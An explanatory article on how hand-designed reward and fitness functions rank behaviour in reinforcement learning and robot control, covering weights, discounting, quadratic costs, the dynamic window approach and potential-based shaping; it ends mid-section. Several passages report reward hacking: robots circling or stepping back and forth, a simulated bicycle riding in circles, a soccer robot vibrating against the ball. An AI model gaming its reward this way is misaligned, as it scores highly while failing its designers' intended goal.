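# Hand-designed reward functions: how they encode preferences and how they go wrong

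## What a reward function is and how it ranks behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, without being shown the right action. After each action, the system receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. It defines success, so a system that learns well ends up doing whatever brings the most reward. Researchers have used the method to train programs for Go, chess and poker, to cool data centres and to drive simulated cars. The reward for a game is easy to write because it can be 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. A car or a robot has no built-in score, so a person usually decides what to measure and how much each measurement should count.

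Suppose a small wheeled robot carries mail down an office corridor. Once a second, its sensors measure its situation, which consists of its position, its speed and its distance from the nearest obstacles. It then takes an action, such as setting a speed for each wheel. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, and learning means changing the policy. Each action leads to a new situation, and the reward function gives a number for that step. A trajectory is one complete run from the mail room to the last desk, including all its situations and actions.

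The learning algorithm tries to increase the total over the whole run, which may mean accepting a poor reward now for better ones later. That total is the return:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the value of each later reward. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 when it comes one step later and as 0.81 when it comes two steps later. If γ is 1, the return is the sum of the rewards.

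The discount factor can change which behaviour ranks highest. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a lecture at the University of Texas at Austin, the computer scientist Brad Knox gives a simple example. A system can go round one of two loops, each two steps long. The left loop yields 1 and then 0, the right loop 0 and then 2. With a discount factor of γ, the comparison is between 1 and 2γ, so the left loop is better when γ is below 0.5 and the right loop when it is above. Knox also calculates that, for a driving system that acts ten times a second, a reward falls to a tenth of its value after about 2 seconds with a factor of 0.9, 23 seconds with 0.99, and nearly four minutes with 0.999. At 0.99, a collision a minute ahead has almost no effect on the total. Knox advises leaving discounting out of the task definition whenever runs have a natural end. The mail robot's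 runs do, so the examples below use plain sums.

### From rewards to a ranking

Every trajectory has a return, which is a single number, so a reward function ranks all possible trajectories from best to worst, with some ties. The ranking can be hard to see from the individual rewards. In a lecture, Knox compares two drives. One car earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and then crashes, for a reward of −1. The other stays parked and earns 0 throughout. Although the crash is penalized, the first drive has a return of 3 and the second has a return of 0, so the drive that ends in a crash ranks higher.

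Economists call an ordering of this kind a preference ordering. In that sense, any reward function is a model of somebody's preferences, accurate or not. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains that the return of a trajectory in reinforcement learning corresponds to its utility in utility theory and, with the sign reversed, to its cost in control engineering.

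The ordering is also complete, which a person's stated preferences almost never are. A designer may have a dozen runs in mind while writing the function, but the function ranks every pair of runs the robot could produce, including runs nobody imagined.

### Weights as exchange rates

Most hand-written reward functions add up several measured quantities:

R = w₁·f₁ + w₂·f₂ + …

Each f is a reward term, such as distance covered or collisions, and each w is the weight that multiplies it. Shi and Knox (2026) defend this form in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* because it is easy to interpret and compute with. It can also represent curved relationships if the designer puts them inside a term, for instance by using the square of the speed.

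A reward function for the mail robot might have two terms, one that subtracts 1 point for each second and one that subtracts 20 points for each bump into something. A careful run that takes 60 seconds with no bumps has a return of −60. A hasty run that takes 45 seconds with one bump has a return of −45 − 20 = −65, so the careful run ranks higher.

The ratio of the two weights makes one bump count as much as 20 seconds. The hasty run saves only 15 seconds, so its bump outweighs the time saved. If the designer had set the penalty for a bump at 10 points, the hasty run would have scored −55 and ranked first. The weights determine this trade-off even if the designer never considered how many seconds a bump is worth and picked 20 because it looked suitably large.

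Only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking. Subtracting 5 points a second and 100 a bump gives exactly the same ranking as subtracting 1 and 20. Shi and Knox describe the weights as the coordinates of an arrow whose direction alone determines the ranking, so a function with five terms has four free numbers to choose. If the designer measures time in minutes instead of seconds, a weight of 1 point has to become 60 to keep the same trade-off between time and bumps, so a list of weights means little to a reader who does not know the units.

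A weighted sum also keeps the trade-off between terms constant. The tenth bump lowers the reward as much as the first, and a bump into a person lowers it as much as a bump into a chair unless the terms distinguish between them. Any term the designer leaves out in effect has a weight of zero. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that counts progress but not the passengers' experience. Under that function, violent acceleration carries no penalty, so even the smallest gain in progress justifies it.

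### Rankings of gambles

The same policy can produce different trajectories, because wheels slip and people step out of doorways. Reinforcement learning therefore compares policies by their expected return, the average of the possible returns weighted by probability. A policy is in effect a gamble over trajectories, so a reward function ranks gambles as well as single trajectories.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car for which a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. Few people would disagree with that order. A drive with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked. These four options make six pairs, and the reward function ranks five of them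 as that person would. The exception is the choice between staying parked and the risky drive.

The problem is the size of the penalty. If a crash scores −90, the gamble and the parked car tie, and if it scores any lower, the parked car ranks higher. If a crash scores −50, they tie when the chance of success is five in six, which is called the indifference point. The three certain outcomes stay in the same order at all of these penalties.

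The designer can't play it safe by setting an enormous penalty, either. If a crash scores −1,000,000 and a successful drive scores 10, staying parked ranks above every policy that crashes more than about once in 100,000 drives. Staying parked may be right above some crash rate, but the designer has chosen that rate by setting these rewards.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an even smaller example. A system can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with a 50% chance of a win and a 50% chance of losing 10. If the win is worth 11, the gamble averages +0.5 and is the better choice, but if the win is worth 9, it averages −0.5 and the safe action is better. The better choice changes even though both versions rank the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss.

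So a designer cannot write the reward function knowing only how a person ranks the outcomes. In utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded on a set of axioms in 1944, numbers that give only an order are called an ordinal utility, and numbers that also determine choices between gambles are called a cardinal utility. A reward function is always a cardinal utility. This is a large part of why picking the numbers is harder than listing priorities, since most people can say that a crash is worse than a delay but very few can say how many times worse.

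### Which changes matter

Some changes to a reward function don't affect what it ranks highest. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return and expected return by that number, so their order stays the same. Adding a constant to the reward at every step sometimes preserves the order too. It does so if runs go on forever with a discount factor below 1, or if they all last the same number of steps, because the constant then adds the same amount to every return. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for endless runs, scaling by a positive number and adding a constant both preserve the ranking of gambles.

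The constant does matter for the mail robot, because its runs differ in length. The table shows the two runs above and a third in which the robot circles in an empty corner until a 300-second time limit. Each step lasts one second.

| Run | Seconds | Bumps | Original return | Every reward × 10 | 1 subtracted per step | 2 added per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 0 | −60 | −600 | −120 | +60 |
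| Hasty | 45 | 1 | −65 | −650 | −110 | +25 |
| Circling | 300 | 0 | −300 | −3,000 | −600 | +300 |

Multiplying every reward by ten keeps the runs in the same order. Subtracting 1 from the reward at each step puts the hasty run first. The robot now loses 2 points per second, so finishing 15 seconds sooner saves the hasty run 30 points, more than the 20 it loses for a bump. Adding 2 at each step instead means the robot earns a point every second, so it scores highest by never delivering the mail.

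A constant reward per step acts as a weight on time, even if the designer doesn't think of it as one. Knox and colleagues give an example in a grid world, a simulated floor of square cells. A penalty of 1 per step teaches a system to reach a goal quickly, but if the reward is +1 per step instead, every optimal policy avoids the goal. They say a constant is harmless only if, from any given situation, all possible runs have the same length. Tasks that end on success or failure usually don't meet this condition.

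Learning systems respond to this in practice. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested systems that learn to copy demonstrations. A second program scores the resemblance, and that score is the reward. When rewards were always positive, the systems failed the task in every environment and prolonged each run to the time limit. Where finishing the task was the only way to end a run, rewards that were always negative worked best, closely followed by rewards that could take either sign. Where a run could also end in other ways, systems trained on negative rewards finished sooner than those trained on rewards of either sign but succeeded less often, since ending a run early also stops the losses.

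Software can also change the ranking without the designer realising. Some learning algorithms clip rewards, replacing any number outside a fixed range with the nearest end of that range. Knox warns about this with an example in which a collision earns −1,000,000 and reaching the destination earns +1. If rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, the collision penalty becomes −1, the same size as the reward for arriving.

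### The written reward and the intended one

The intended objective is what the designer, or the people the system affects, want from the system, whether or not anyone has written it down. For a self-driving car, Knox and colleagues count passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians, cyclists and nearby residents among those people, and they expect values to differ by region. These people care about progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, comfort and pollution. The designer's few terms and weights have to stand in for all of these concerns, so researchers call the written function a proxy reward.

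A reward function can depart from the intended objective through its terms as well as its weights. No sensor measures happiness or discomfort, so a designer has to find something measurable that tracks them. In a driving example by Shi and Knox, peak acceleration stands in for collisions, and a satisfaction score stands in for passengers' comfort. A car that brakes hard to avoid hitting a child could score badly on peak acceleration.

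A proxy reward is misspecified when it differs from the intended objective in a way that changes which behaviour ranks higher. Making every reward ten times too large is therefore not misspecification, but adding an unintended constant to the reward at each step may well be.

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward while failing the intended objective. In a simple example from Knox, a robot gets 1 point for every step towards its goal and 0 for any other step. The robot can keep earning points by stepping back and forth, but would stop earning them if it reached the goal. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies that the learning system is at fault, when the system correctly maximised a flawed function that someone else wrote. A misspecified reward function can also produce less absurd behaviour. If the mail robot loses 10 points for a bump instead of 20, it delivers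 all the mail 15 seconds faster but hits something on every trip.

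## Scoring speed, turning and clearance in the first mobile robots, up to 1997

Engineers and economists had worked out ways of choosing weights long before anyone trained a car with rewards. Control engineers met the problem whenever they designed an autopilot or a motor controller. Such a device holds some quantity near a target, and doing so takes force, fuel or electric current. From about 1960, a standard approach was to put a price on both error and effort and to minimise the total cost:

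J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

Here x is the list of errors at a given moment, u is the list of efforts, and the matrices Q and R hold the weights. In the simplest version, the cost at each moment is q₁x₁² + q₂x₂² + … for the errors plus r₁u₁² + r₂u₂² + … for the efforts. For a machine with linear dynamics, a known formula gives the best controller for any reasonable choice of Q and R, so the designer mainly has to pick the weights. In a video tutorial, MathWorks, the maker of the engineering software MATLAB, compares this to choosing how to get to work when both time and money matter, and advises setting the weights by "our own personal preferences".

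The effect of a weight can be hard to guess. Suppose a cart on a frictionless track has to return to a mark, and its cost at each moment is w times the squared distance from the mark plus the squared force. Raising w from 1 to 16 makes the cart return in half the time and makes the first push four times as hard.

Bryson's rule, suggested in Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho's textbook *Applied Optimal Control*, gives starting values for the weights. Each weight is 1 divided by the square of the largest acceptable value of that error or effort. If the designer can accept an error of 0.1 metres and a force of 5 newtons, the weights are 100 and 0.04, and each quantity adds 1 to the cost when it reaches its limit. The designer then simulates the result and adjusts the weights by trial and error.

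The rule lets an engineer set the weights from limits, which engineers often know, instead of exchange rates, which hardly anyone knows. The limits still imply an exchange rate. An error of 10 centimetres now adds the same penalty as a force of 5 newtons for the same length of time, whether or not the designer considers them equally bad. The rule doesn't enforce the limits either. An error of 20 centimetres adds a penalty of 4 instead of 1, and the controller will allow it if preventing it would add a larger penalty.

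### When separate scores can be added

The quadratic cost and the mail robot's reward both add up a separate score for each quantity. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out when a person's preferences allow this. For choices between gambles, the condition is additive independence, which means the person cares only about how likely each value of each quantity is, not which values occur together. Otherwise, no sum of separate scores can represent the person's preferences, even if each score is a curve instead of a straight line.

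Driving breaks the condition. Suppose a coin toss decides a car's speed and its distance from the car in front:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 km/h, 60 m gap | 30 km/h, 10 m gap |
| B | 100 km/h, 10 m gap | 30 km/h, 60 m gap |

Both gambles give an even chance of each speed and an even chance of each gap, so adding a speed score to a gap score gives them the same expected total, whatever the scores are. But a car at 100 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.36 seconds, which leaves a driver almost no time to react, while a car at 30 km/h takes 1.2 seconds, so almost anyone would choose gamble A. Changing the weights can't fix this. The designer has to change the terms, for instance by measuring the gap in seconds instead of metres.

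When nothing is uncertain and there are at least three quantities, a weaker condition is enough, namely that the exchange rate between any two does not depend on the levels of the others. Driving can violate this condition too, since a sensible driver gives up more speed for an extra 10 metres of gap on ice than on a dry road.

Keeney and Raiffa also found a condition that leads to either a sum or a form of product. Preferences between gambles on some of the quantities must stay the same whatever the fixed values of the others. In a product, the value of one quantity can depend on the level of another. One of the best-known early scores for a real robot was a product.

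### A product of speed, straightness and clearance

Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, used artificial evolution to produce a controller for a real robot. The controller was a small neural network that connected the robot's sensors to its motors. The robot, Khepera, was a 70-gram disc 55 millimetres across, with two wheels and eight infrared proximity sensors, six at one end and two at the other. It drove around a looped corridor, 8 to 12 centimetres wide, in a box of about 80 by 50 centimetres.

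Each generation had 80 networks with different connection strengths. Each network drove the robot for 80 actions of 0.3 seconds each while a computer recorded its score. Networks with higher scores were more likely to have offspring, which were copies with some random changes. A generation took about 39 minutes, so 100 generations took about 65 hours.

Researchers in this field call the score a fitness function. It ranks behaviour just as a reward function does, although here the ranking decides which networks reproduce. The formula was:

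Φ = V · (1 − √Δv) · (1 − i)

V is the average rotation speed of the two wheels, Δv is the difference between their speeds, and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor. All three lie between 0 and 1. The first factor rewards speed, the second rewards straight driving, and the third rewards distance from obstacles.

Weights would not affect the ranking in this formula, since doubling V, for example, would double every score. The designers expressed their preferences through the shape of each factor, including the square root in the straightness factor. If Δv is 0.04, that factor falls to 0.8, and the robot has to go 25% faster to match the score it would get by driving straight. Without the square root, the factor would be 0.96, and the robot would only have to go about 4% faster.

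In the first generations, the best networks drove the robot straight ahead at about 2 millimetres per second, while most of the others made it spin on the spot. By about the 50th generation, the best ones drove smooth laps without touching the walls. After that only their speed increased, levelling off at 48 millimetres per second in open stretches. The robot could do 80, but it never reached that speed, even though Floreano and Mondada continued to the 200th generation.

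They attribute this to the sensors, which updated only every 0.3 seconds. At full speed the robot would have travelled 24 millimetres between readings, with only about 12 millimetres to spare on each side in the narrowest passages, so it would often have hit a wall before detecting it. The formula contains no speed limit, so the cruising speed came from the trade-off between V and i in this corridor with these sensors. The formula also scores driving forwards and backwards the same, yet in every run the robots came to drive with the six-sensor end in front. Robots that drove the other way tended to get stuck in corners.

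Mondada and Floreano report in *Evolution of neural control structures* that they first tried V · (1 − i), which seemed to them the best measure of fast driving without collisions. The robots that evolved drove in circles just small enough to fit into the largest open space. They scored well without going anywhere because their wheels turned fast and their sensor readings stayed low. The researchers then added a penalty for turning and tried several versions before settling on the square root in the published formula.

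The same two-factor score worked well in another experiment, which gave the robot a simulated battery that lasted about 20 seconds. The robot could recharge it by crossing a black patch of floor beside a lamp, and a run could last up to 60 seconds. The score had no term for the battery or the patch, but after about 150 generations the best robots were surviving to the time limit and spending about 90% of their time away from the charger. Each extra step could only add to the score, so a robot that stayed alive longer could score higher. The same incentive kept the mail robot circling when it got a point for every uneventful second, but here it led to useful behavior.

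Wales, Wells and Meeden, in *Nature versus Nurture in Evolutionary Computation*, had similar trouble with a simulated Khepera in a labyrinth. They wanted it to stay midway between the walls, so they first rewarded equal sensor readings on both sides. Evolution kept producing simpler behaviour that scored well, and each fix made the formula more unwieldy. They then rewarded only the share of the floor the robot covered, measured on a grid, but robots often weaved from side to side to pass through more squares. The most reliable drivers evolved under a score that rewarded fast, straight motion and penalised collisions, but only when the training labyrinth had bends of many different angles. Each combination of score and labyrinth had only four evolutionary runs, so the comparison is at most suggestive.

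### A weighted sum behind a hard limit

Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1996), in *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*, applied a fixed rule before scoring the robot's possible motions. Several times a second, the robot compares the motions available to it and carries out the best one. The method involves no learning. They described it again in *The Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (1997).

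Each candidate motion combines a forward speed and a turning speed, which together move the robot along an arc. The robot first narrows the candidates to those its motors can reach before the next decision. This set is called the dynamic window. Richardson (2005), in *Rapid, High Precision Control in Tightly Constrained Environments*, gives the original settings as a decision every 0.25 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 20 centimetres per second squared, so the forward speed can change by at most 5 centimetres per second between decisions. With a fairly fine spacing of speeds, Richardson counts about 130 candidates.

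The robot then discards every candidate that would not let it stop before the nearest obstacle on the arc. Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate. If the robot brakes as hard as it accelerates, it needs 40 centimetres to stop from a speed of 40 centimetres per second. From 95 centimetres per second, the highest speed Fox and colleagues report for their robot RHINO, it would need about 2.3 metres.

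Only the surviving candidates get a score, which Belker and Schulz, in *Local Action Planning for Mobile Robot Collision Avoidance*, write as:

G = σ(α · heading + β · clearance + γ · speed)

Heading is 180 degrees minus the angle between the robot's direction and the target. Clearance is the distance to the nearest obstacle on the arc, and σ is a smoothing step meant to keep the robot further from obstacles at its sides. Richardson reports that each term is scaled between 0 and 1 and that the published weights are 0.8 for heading, 0.1 for clearance and 0.1 for speed.

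With these weights, going from a standstill to top speed adds 0.1 to the score. Going from the lowest clearance to the highest adds the same amount, as does pointing 22.5 degrees closer to the target. Clearance can have such a small weight because the stopping rule has already removed the motions that would end in a crash. Even so, Richardson points out that the method doesn't guarantee that the robot will steer towards free space, since clearance is "only a weighted factor" in the final choice.

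The stopping rule doesn't guarantee arrival either. Petter Ögren and Naomi Leonard describe the method as safe by construction, but say that one can construct cases in which the robot never reaches its goal. Belker and Schulz found such cases in practice. They gave a robot targets 1 to 5 metres ahead in a university office, and in many situations it could not reach the target with the original score. A U-shaped obstacle can trap the robot because every way out begins by turning away from the target, which lowers the heading score. Belker and Schulz solved this by planning a route on a local map, then scoring each motion by its progress along good routes. When they added a penalty for clearance below a threshold, the robot completed its course about 15% faster than with a score based on distance alone.

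The weights remain a practical nuisance. A version of the method became a standard part of ROS, a widely used collection of robot software. It calculates a cost, so lower is better, from the distance to a planned path, the distance to a nearby goal and the highest obstacle cost on the arc. Zheng (2016), in *ROS Navigation Tuning Guide*, reports the effects of changing the weights:

- A higher weight on distance to the path keeps the robot closer to the planned route.
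- A higher weight on distance to the goal makes it readier to leave that route.
- A high weight on obstacles makes it indecisive, and it gets stuck in place.

Zheng's own settings for one robot were 32 for the path, 20 for the goal and 0.02 for obstacles. The obstacle weight has more effect than its size suggests, because distances are in metres while the obstacle penalty runs from 0 to 254. At the top of that scale, an obstacle adds about 5 to the total penalty, as much as ending up 16 centimetres further from the path. The software rejects colliding arcs separately, so the robot will not drive into a wall even to end up 17 centimetres closer to the path.

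Engineers still write these scores by hand. *Gradient Field-Based Dynamic Window Approach for Collision Avoidance in Complex Environments* (2025) describes an objective fixed in advance, usually with one term for avoiding collisions and one for following the target. *Dynamic Adaptive Dynamic Window Approach* uses a neural network to change the weights as the robot's surroundings change.

### The same three motions under each rule

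Multiplying scores, adding them and imposing a hard limit can each lead a robot to choose a different one of the same three motions. Suppose a robot has a top speed of 80 centimetres per second and brakes at 20 centimetres per second squared. Its clearance score rises from 0 at contact to 1 at a distance of 2 metres. The target is straight ahead, with an obstacle in the way 20 centimetres from the robot. The robot can drive straight at the target at full speed, veer 36 degrees off at half speed along an arc that is free for 160 centimetres, or turn 18 degrees on the spot. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example leaves out the dynamic window and treats all three motions as available.

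| Motion | Heading | Clearance | Speed | Sum (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | Product | Stopping distance | Free distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 160 cm | 20 cm |
| Veer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 40 cm | 160 cm |
| Turn on the spot | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0 cm | no obstacle |

The sum alone ranks the dash first because the dash's good heading and high speed outweigh the danger. It would still rank first, with a score of 0.90, even if the robot were already touching the obstacle.

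Veering scores highest under the product, because a clearance of 0.1 cuts the dash's score to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. The effect of a change in clearance depends on its starting value. Raising clearance from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only an eighth. The same increase therefore helps most when applied to whichever quantity is closest to zero, but if any quantity is zero, so is the whole score. Turning on the spot scores 0 because the robot isn't moving forward, and a full-speed collision would score 0 too. Floreano and Mondada's formula has the same property. A parked robot, a robot spinning on the spot and a robot pressed against a wall can all score 0, so the formula can't be used to rank a crash below standing still, which hardly matters for a 70-gram robot but would for a car.

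Applying the stopping rule before calculating the sum excludes the dash, because the robot needs 160 centimetres to stop and has only 20. Turning on the spot then has the highest score, 0.82. No bonus for speed or heading can make the dash eligible again. Reinforcement learning researchers later used constraints for a similar purpose.

A designer who can only use the sum could raise the weight on clearance. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, turning on the spot scores 0.83, the dash 0.82 and veering 0.77. The robot then turns on the spot instead of dashing and doesn't go anywhere, much like the indecisive robots that Zheng describes. With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, veering scores highest at 0.71, against 0.67 for turning and 0.64 for the dash. But those weights also remove most of the original emphasis on heading for the target, which would change the robot's choices even where there are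 no obstacles.

A hard limit avoids this side effect, but the designer has to set it correctly. At full speed, an obstacle 159 centimetres away rules a motion out, while one 161 centimetres away does not, although the clearance scores are almost the same. The limit also depends on an assumed braking rate. If a wet floor halves the actual rate, the robot needs 80 centimetres instead of 40 to stop from half speed, and it can hit an obstacle 60 centimetres ahead even though the motion passed the test.

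## Rewards added to speed up learning, 1998 to 2010

Floreano and Mondada's robot could score from its first action, because any robot that turns its wheels has some speed. Many tasks give no such early signal. If a robot earns 1 point for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise, it learns nothing until it gets there by accident. If reaching the goal takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, a robot choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. All the failures have the same return, so the learning algorithm can't use them to determine which way to change the policy.

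To speed up learning, designers use reward shaping, which adds rewards for partial progress, such as a point for each metre covered in the right direction. The learner receives R + F, where R is the task's own reward and F is the added reward. F provides early and frequent feedback, but the learner maximises the sum, so F can change which behaviour ranks highest.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

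In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their first experiments rewarded riding towards the goal but did not penalise riding away from it. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage from their paper that Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

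Suppose the bicycle earns 1 point for each metre it moves towards a goal 1,000 metres away, and loses none for moving away from it. A straight ride earns 1,000 points and ends. If the bicycle rides in a circle with a radius of 20 metres, it gets 40 metres closer during one half of each lap and 40 metres further away during the other, so each lap earns 40 points. After 26 laps the total is 1,040, and it grows for as long as the bicycle stays upright. A prize for reaching the goal only delays the point at which circling earns more. With a prize of 10,000 points, that happens on lap 276.

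If the rider loses 1 point for each metre it moves away from the goal, the points from every lap sum to zero. The straight ride still earns 1,000 points, and so does any other ride that reaches the goal, because on a detour the rider loses as many points on the way out as it gains on the way back.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) recounts a similar case from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate, because each new contact earned another reward and losing contact brought no penalty.

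### The potential-based shaping theorem

Ng and colleagues proved that a designer can add any reward of the following form without changing which policies are best:

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before a step and s′ the situation after it. Φ (phi) is the potential, a function that gives each situation a number. For the bicycle, it could be minus the distance to the goal. For the soccer robot, it could be 1 while the robot touches the ball and 0 otherwise, so the robot would receive a penalty for losing contact before it could receive a reward for regaining it.

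To see why the best policies survive, add up the extra rewards along a run of three steps, writing Φ₀ for the potential at the start, Φ₁ for the potential after the first step, and so on:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

When the added rewards are discounted and summed over a run of T steps, each potential between the first and last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes to γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀. If the potential is zero wherever a run ends, the total is −Φ₀. In an endless run with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, γᵀΦ_T shrinks to zero as T grows, so the total again approaches −Φ₀.

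A potential therefore changes the return of every run from the same starting point by the same amount. The runs stay in the same order, and so do gambles over runs, because every policy's expected return shifts by that amount too. By contrast, a constant added at every step could reorder the mail robot's runs because they differed in length. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal under a potential.

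Without the γ in the formula, a robot could gain reward by repeatedly moving back and forth. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot steps from a place with a potential of 0 to one with a potential of 10, then back again. If the added reward were just the difference in potential, the robot would get +10 and then −10. The −10 would be discounted to −9, so the round trip would gain 1 point. Under the formula, the robot gets 9 and then −10, which is again discounted to −9, so the round trip gains nothing.

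The zero at the end also matters because, without it, a run that stops at a time limit keeps a bonus that depends on where it stopped, which the learner can influence. Forbes and colleagues credit Marek Grześ with this 2017 correction, which came eighteen years after the theorem.

The theorem also has a converse, which *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) explains. For any addition that lacks this form, there is some task in which every policy that is best with the addition is suboptimal without it. This need not be true of every task, so a designer who knows the task at hand may be able to use a different bonus without changing which policies are best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by identifying all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies.

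Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that the potential Φ can be interpreted as an adjustment to a learner's starting estimates. Many learning algorithms keep a table with an estimated return for each action in each situation, and correct the estimates as they gain experience. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives the added reward with one that doesn't, but that starts with Φ added to its estimates. Given the same experiences, both make identical corrections, and under nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions they also behave identically.

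A potential is thus a first guess about how promising each situation is, and experience can correct it. The bicycle's original bonus was different, because the agent would have kept receiving it however much experience it gained. The ideal potential is the return that the best policy would achieve from each situation. Ng and colleagues approximated this in a grid world where a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. They divided the number of squares left to the goal by 0.8 and made the result negative.

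### The same best policy, but different learning

The theorem does not cover the speed of learning, or what happens before learning is complete. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this with a simulated robot in a small grid. A line of lava with a single gap separates the robot from its goal, and the robot sees only a patch of 7 by 7 squares. It earns up to 1 point for reaching the goal, and stepping into lava ends the run with nothing. They trained ten robots with each of several added rewards:

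| Added reward | Average success rate over training | Early runs that ended in lava | Robots that never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 22.5% | 1 of 10 |
| Potential based on straight-line distance | 45% | 53.3% | 3 of 10 |
| Potential based on shortest safe path | 84% | 28.9% | 0 of 10 |
| Straight-line progress, no penalty for retreat | 0% | 7.7% | 10 of 10 |

The bonus in the last row has the same flaw as the bicycle's reward. Stepping back and forth between two squares earned up to about 2 points after discounting, more than the task's own reward for reaching the goal. These robots also had the fewest deaths, presumably because they seldom tried to cross. Ten more robots, trained with the same bonus on a map with a wall instead of lava, also never learned the task.

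Both potentials leave the best policy essentially unchanged, but only the shortest-path potential helped. With ten robots each, the difference between 45% and 56% is too small to count. The shortest-path potential leads to the gap in the lava, while the straight-line potential can lead to the lava.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the formula to predict another cause of the extra deaths. Their potentials rise from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, but the potential has to be 0 wherever a run ends, including in lava. Halfway along, a robot with the straight-line potential earns about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. The added rewards come to the same discounted total whether the robot dies or reaches the goal, so they never make dying the better policy, but an untrained robot hasn't yet learned this and responds to the immediate reward.

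Even the better potential was unreliable. On the map with a wall, when the robots had a smaller field of view, 3 of 10 trained with the shortest-path potential went in loops and never learned the task, while all 10 trained without an added reward learned it. The researchers suspected that the cause was a small bonus this potential gives at every step, even for standing still. They shifted the potential, which turned the bonus into a penalty, but 2 of 10 robots still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

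The theorem also implies that adding a potential won't fix flaws in the original reward. If the mail robot's penalty for a bump is too small, the hasty run will still rank first, whatever potential the designer adds.

### Choosing a reward to suit a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, were willing to change the best policies, which Ng and colleagues had wanted to leave unchanged. They measured success with a fitness function separate from the reward, and defined the optimal reward as the one that leads a given learner to the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call the search for this reward the optimal reward problem.

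In their first experiment, a simulated animal lives for 75,000 steps in a grid of 6 by 6 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by 1 for each step on which it is not hungry, and a meal lasts one step. Drinking adds no fitness, but the animal can't eat while thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one was:

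| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Animals trained on this reward gained much more fitness than animals trained on any reward that depended on hunger alone. The difference of 0.04 in the top row penalises thirst. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward had such a penalty, but its size had to fall within a narrow range. When the penalty was too large, the animals drank so much that they didn't eat often enough.

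This table is not a statement of preferences. It gives a fed but thirsty animal twice the reward of a fed animal that isn't thirsty, which nobody wanted, and the fitness function assigned no value to water. The thirst penalty helped because it gave the learner an immediate reason to do something whose benefit came only several steps later.

A second experiment made the delay longer. Food came in boxes, which were empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry animal a slightly higher reward when a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). Animals trained on it learned to open boxes while they were still empty, and began eating as soon as the food appeared. Animals rewarded only according to hunger had to start learning at that point.

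Sorg, Singh and Lewis traced this advantage to the learner's limits in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010). Their simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors. When it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so the obvious reward is 1 per worm. In one experiment, the bird could see a worm only when they were on the same square, and it could not remember which corridors it had already checked.

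| Bird | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for worms | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Acting at random | 0.0060 | 167 |
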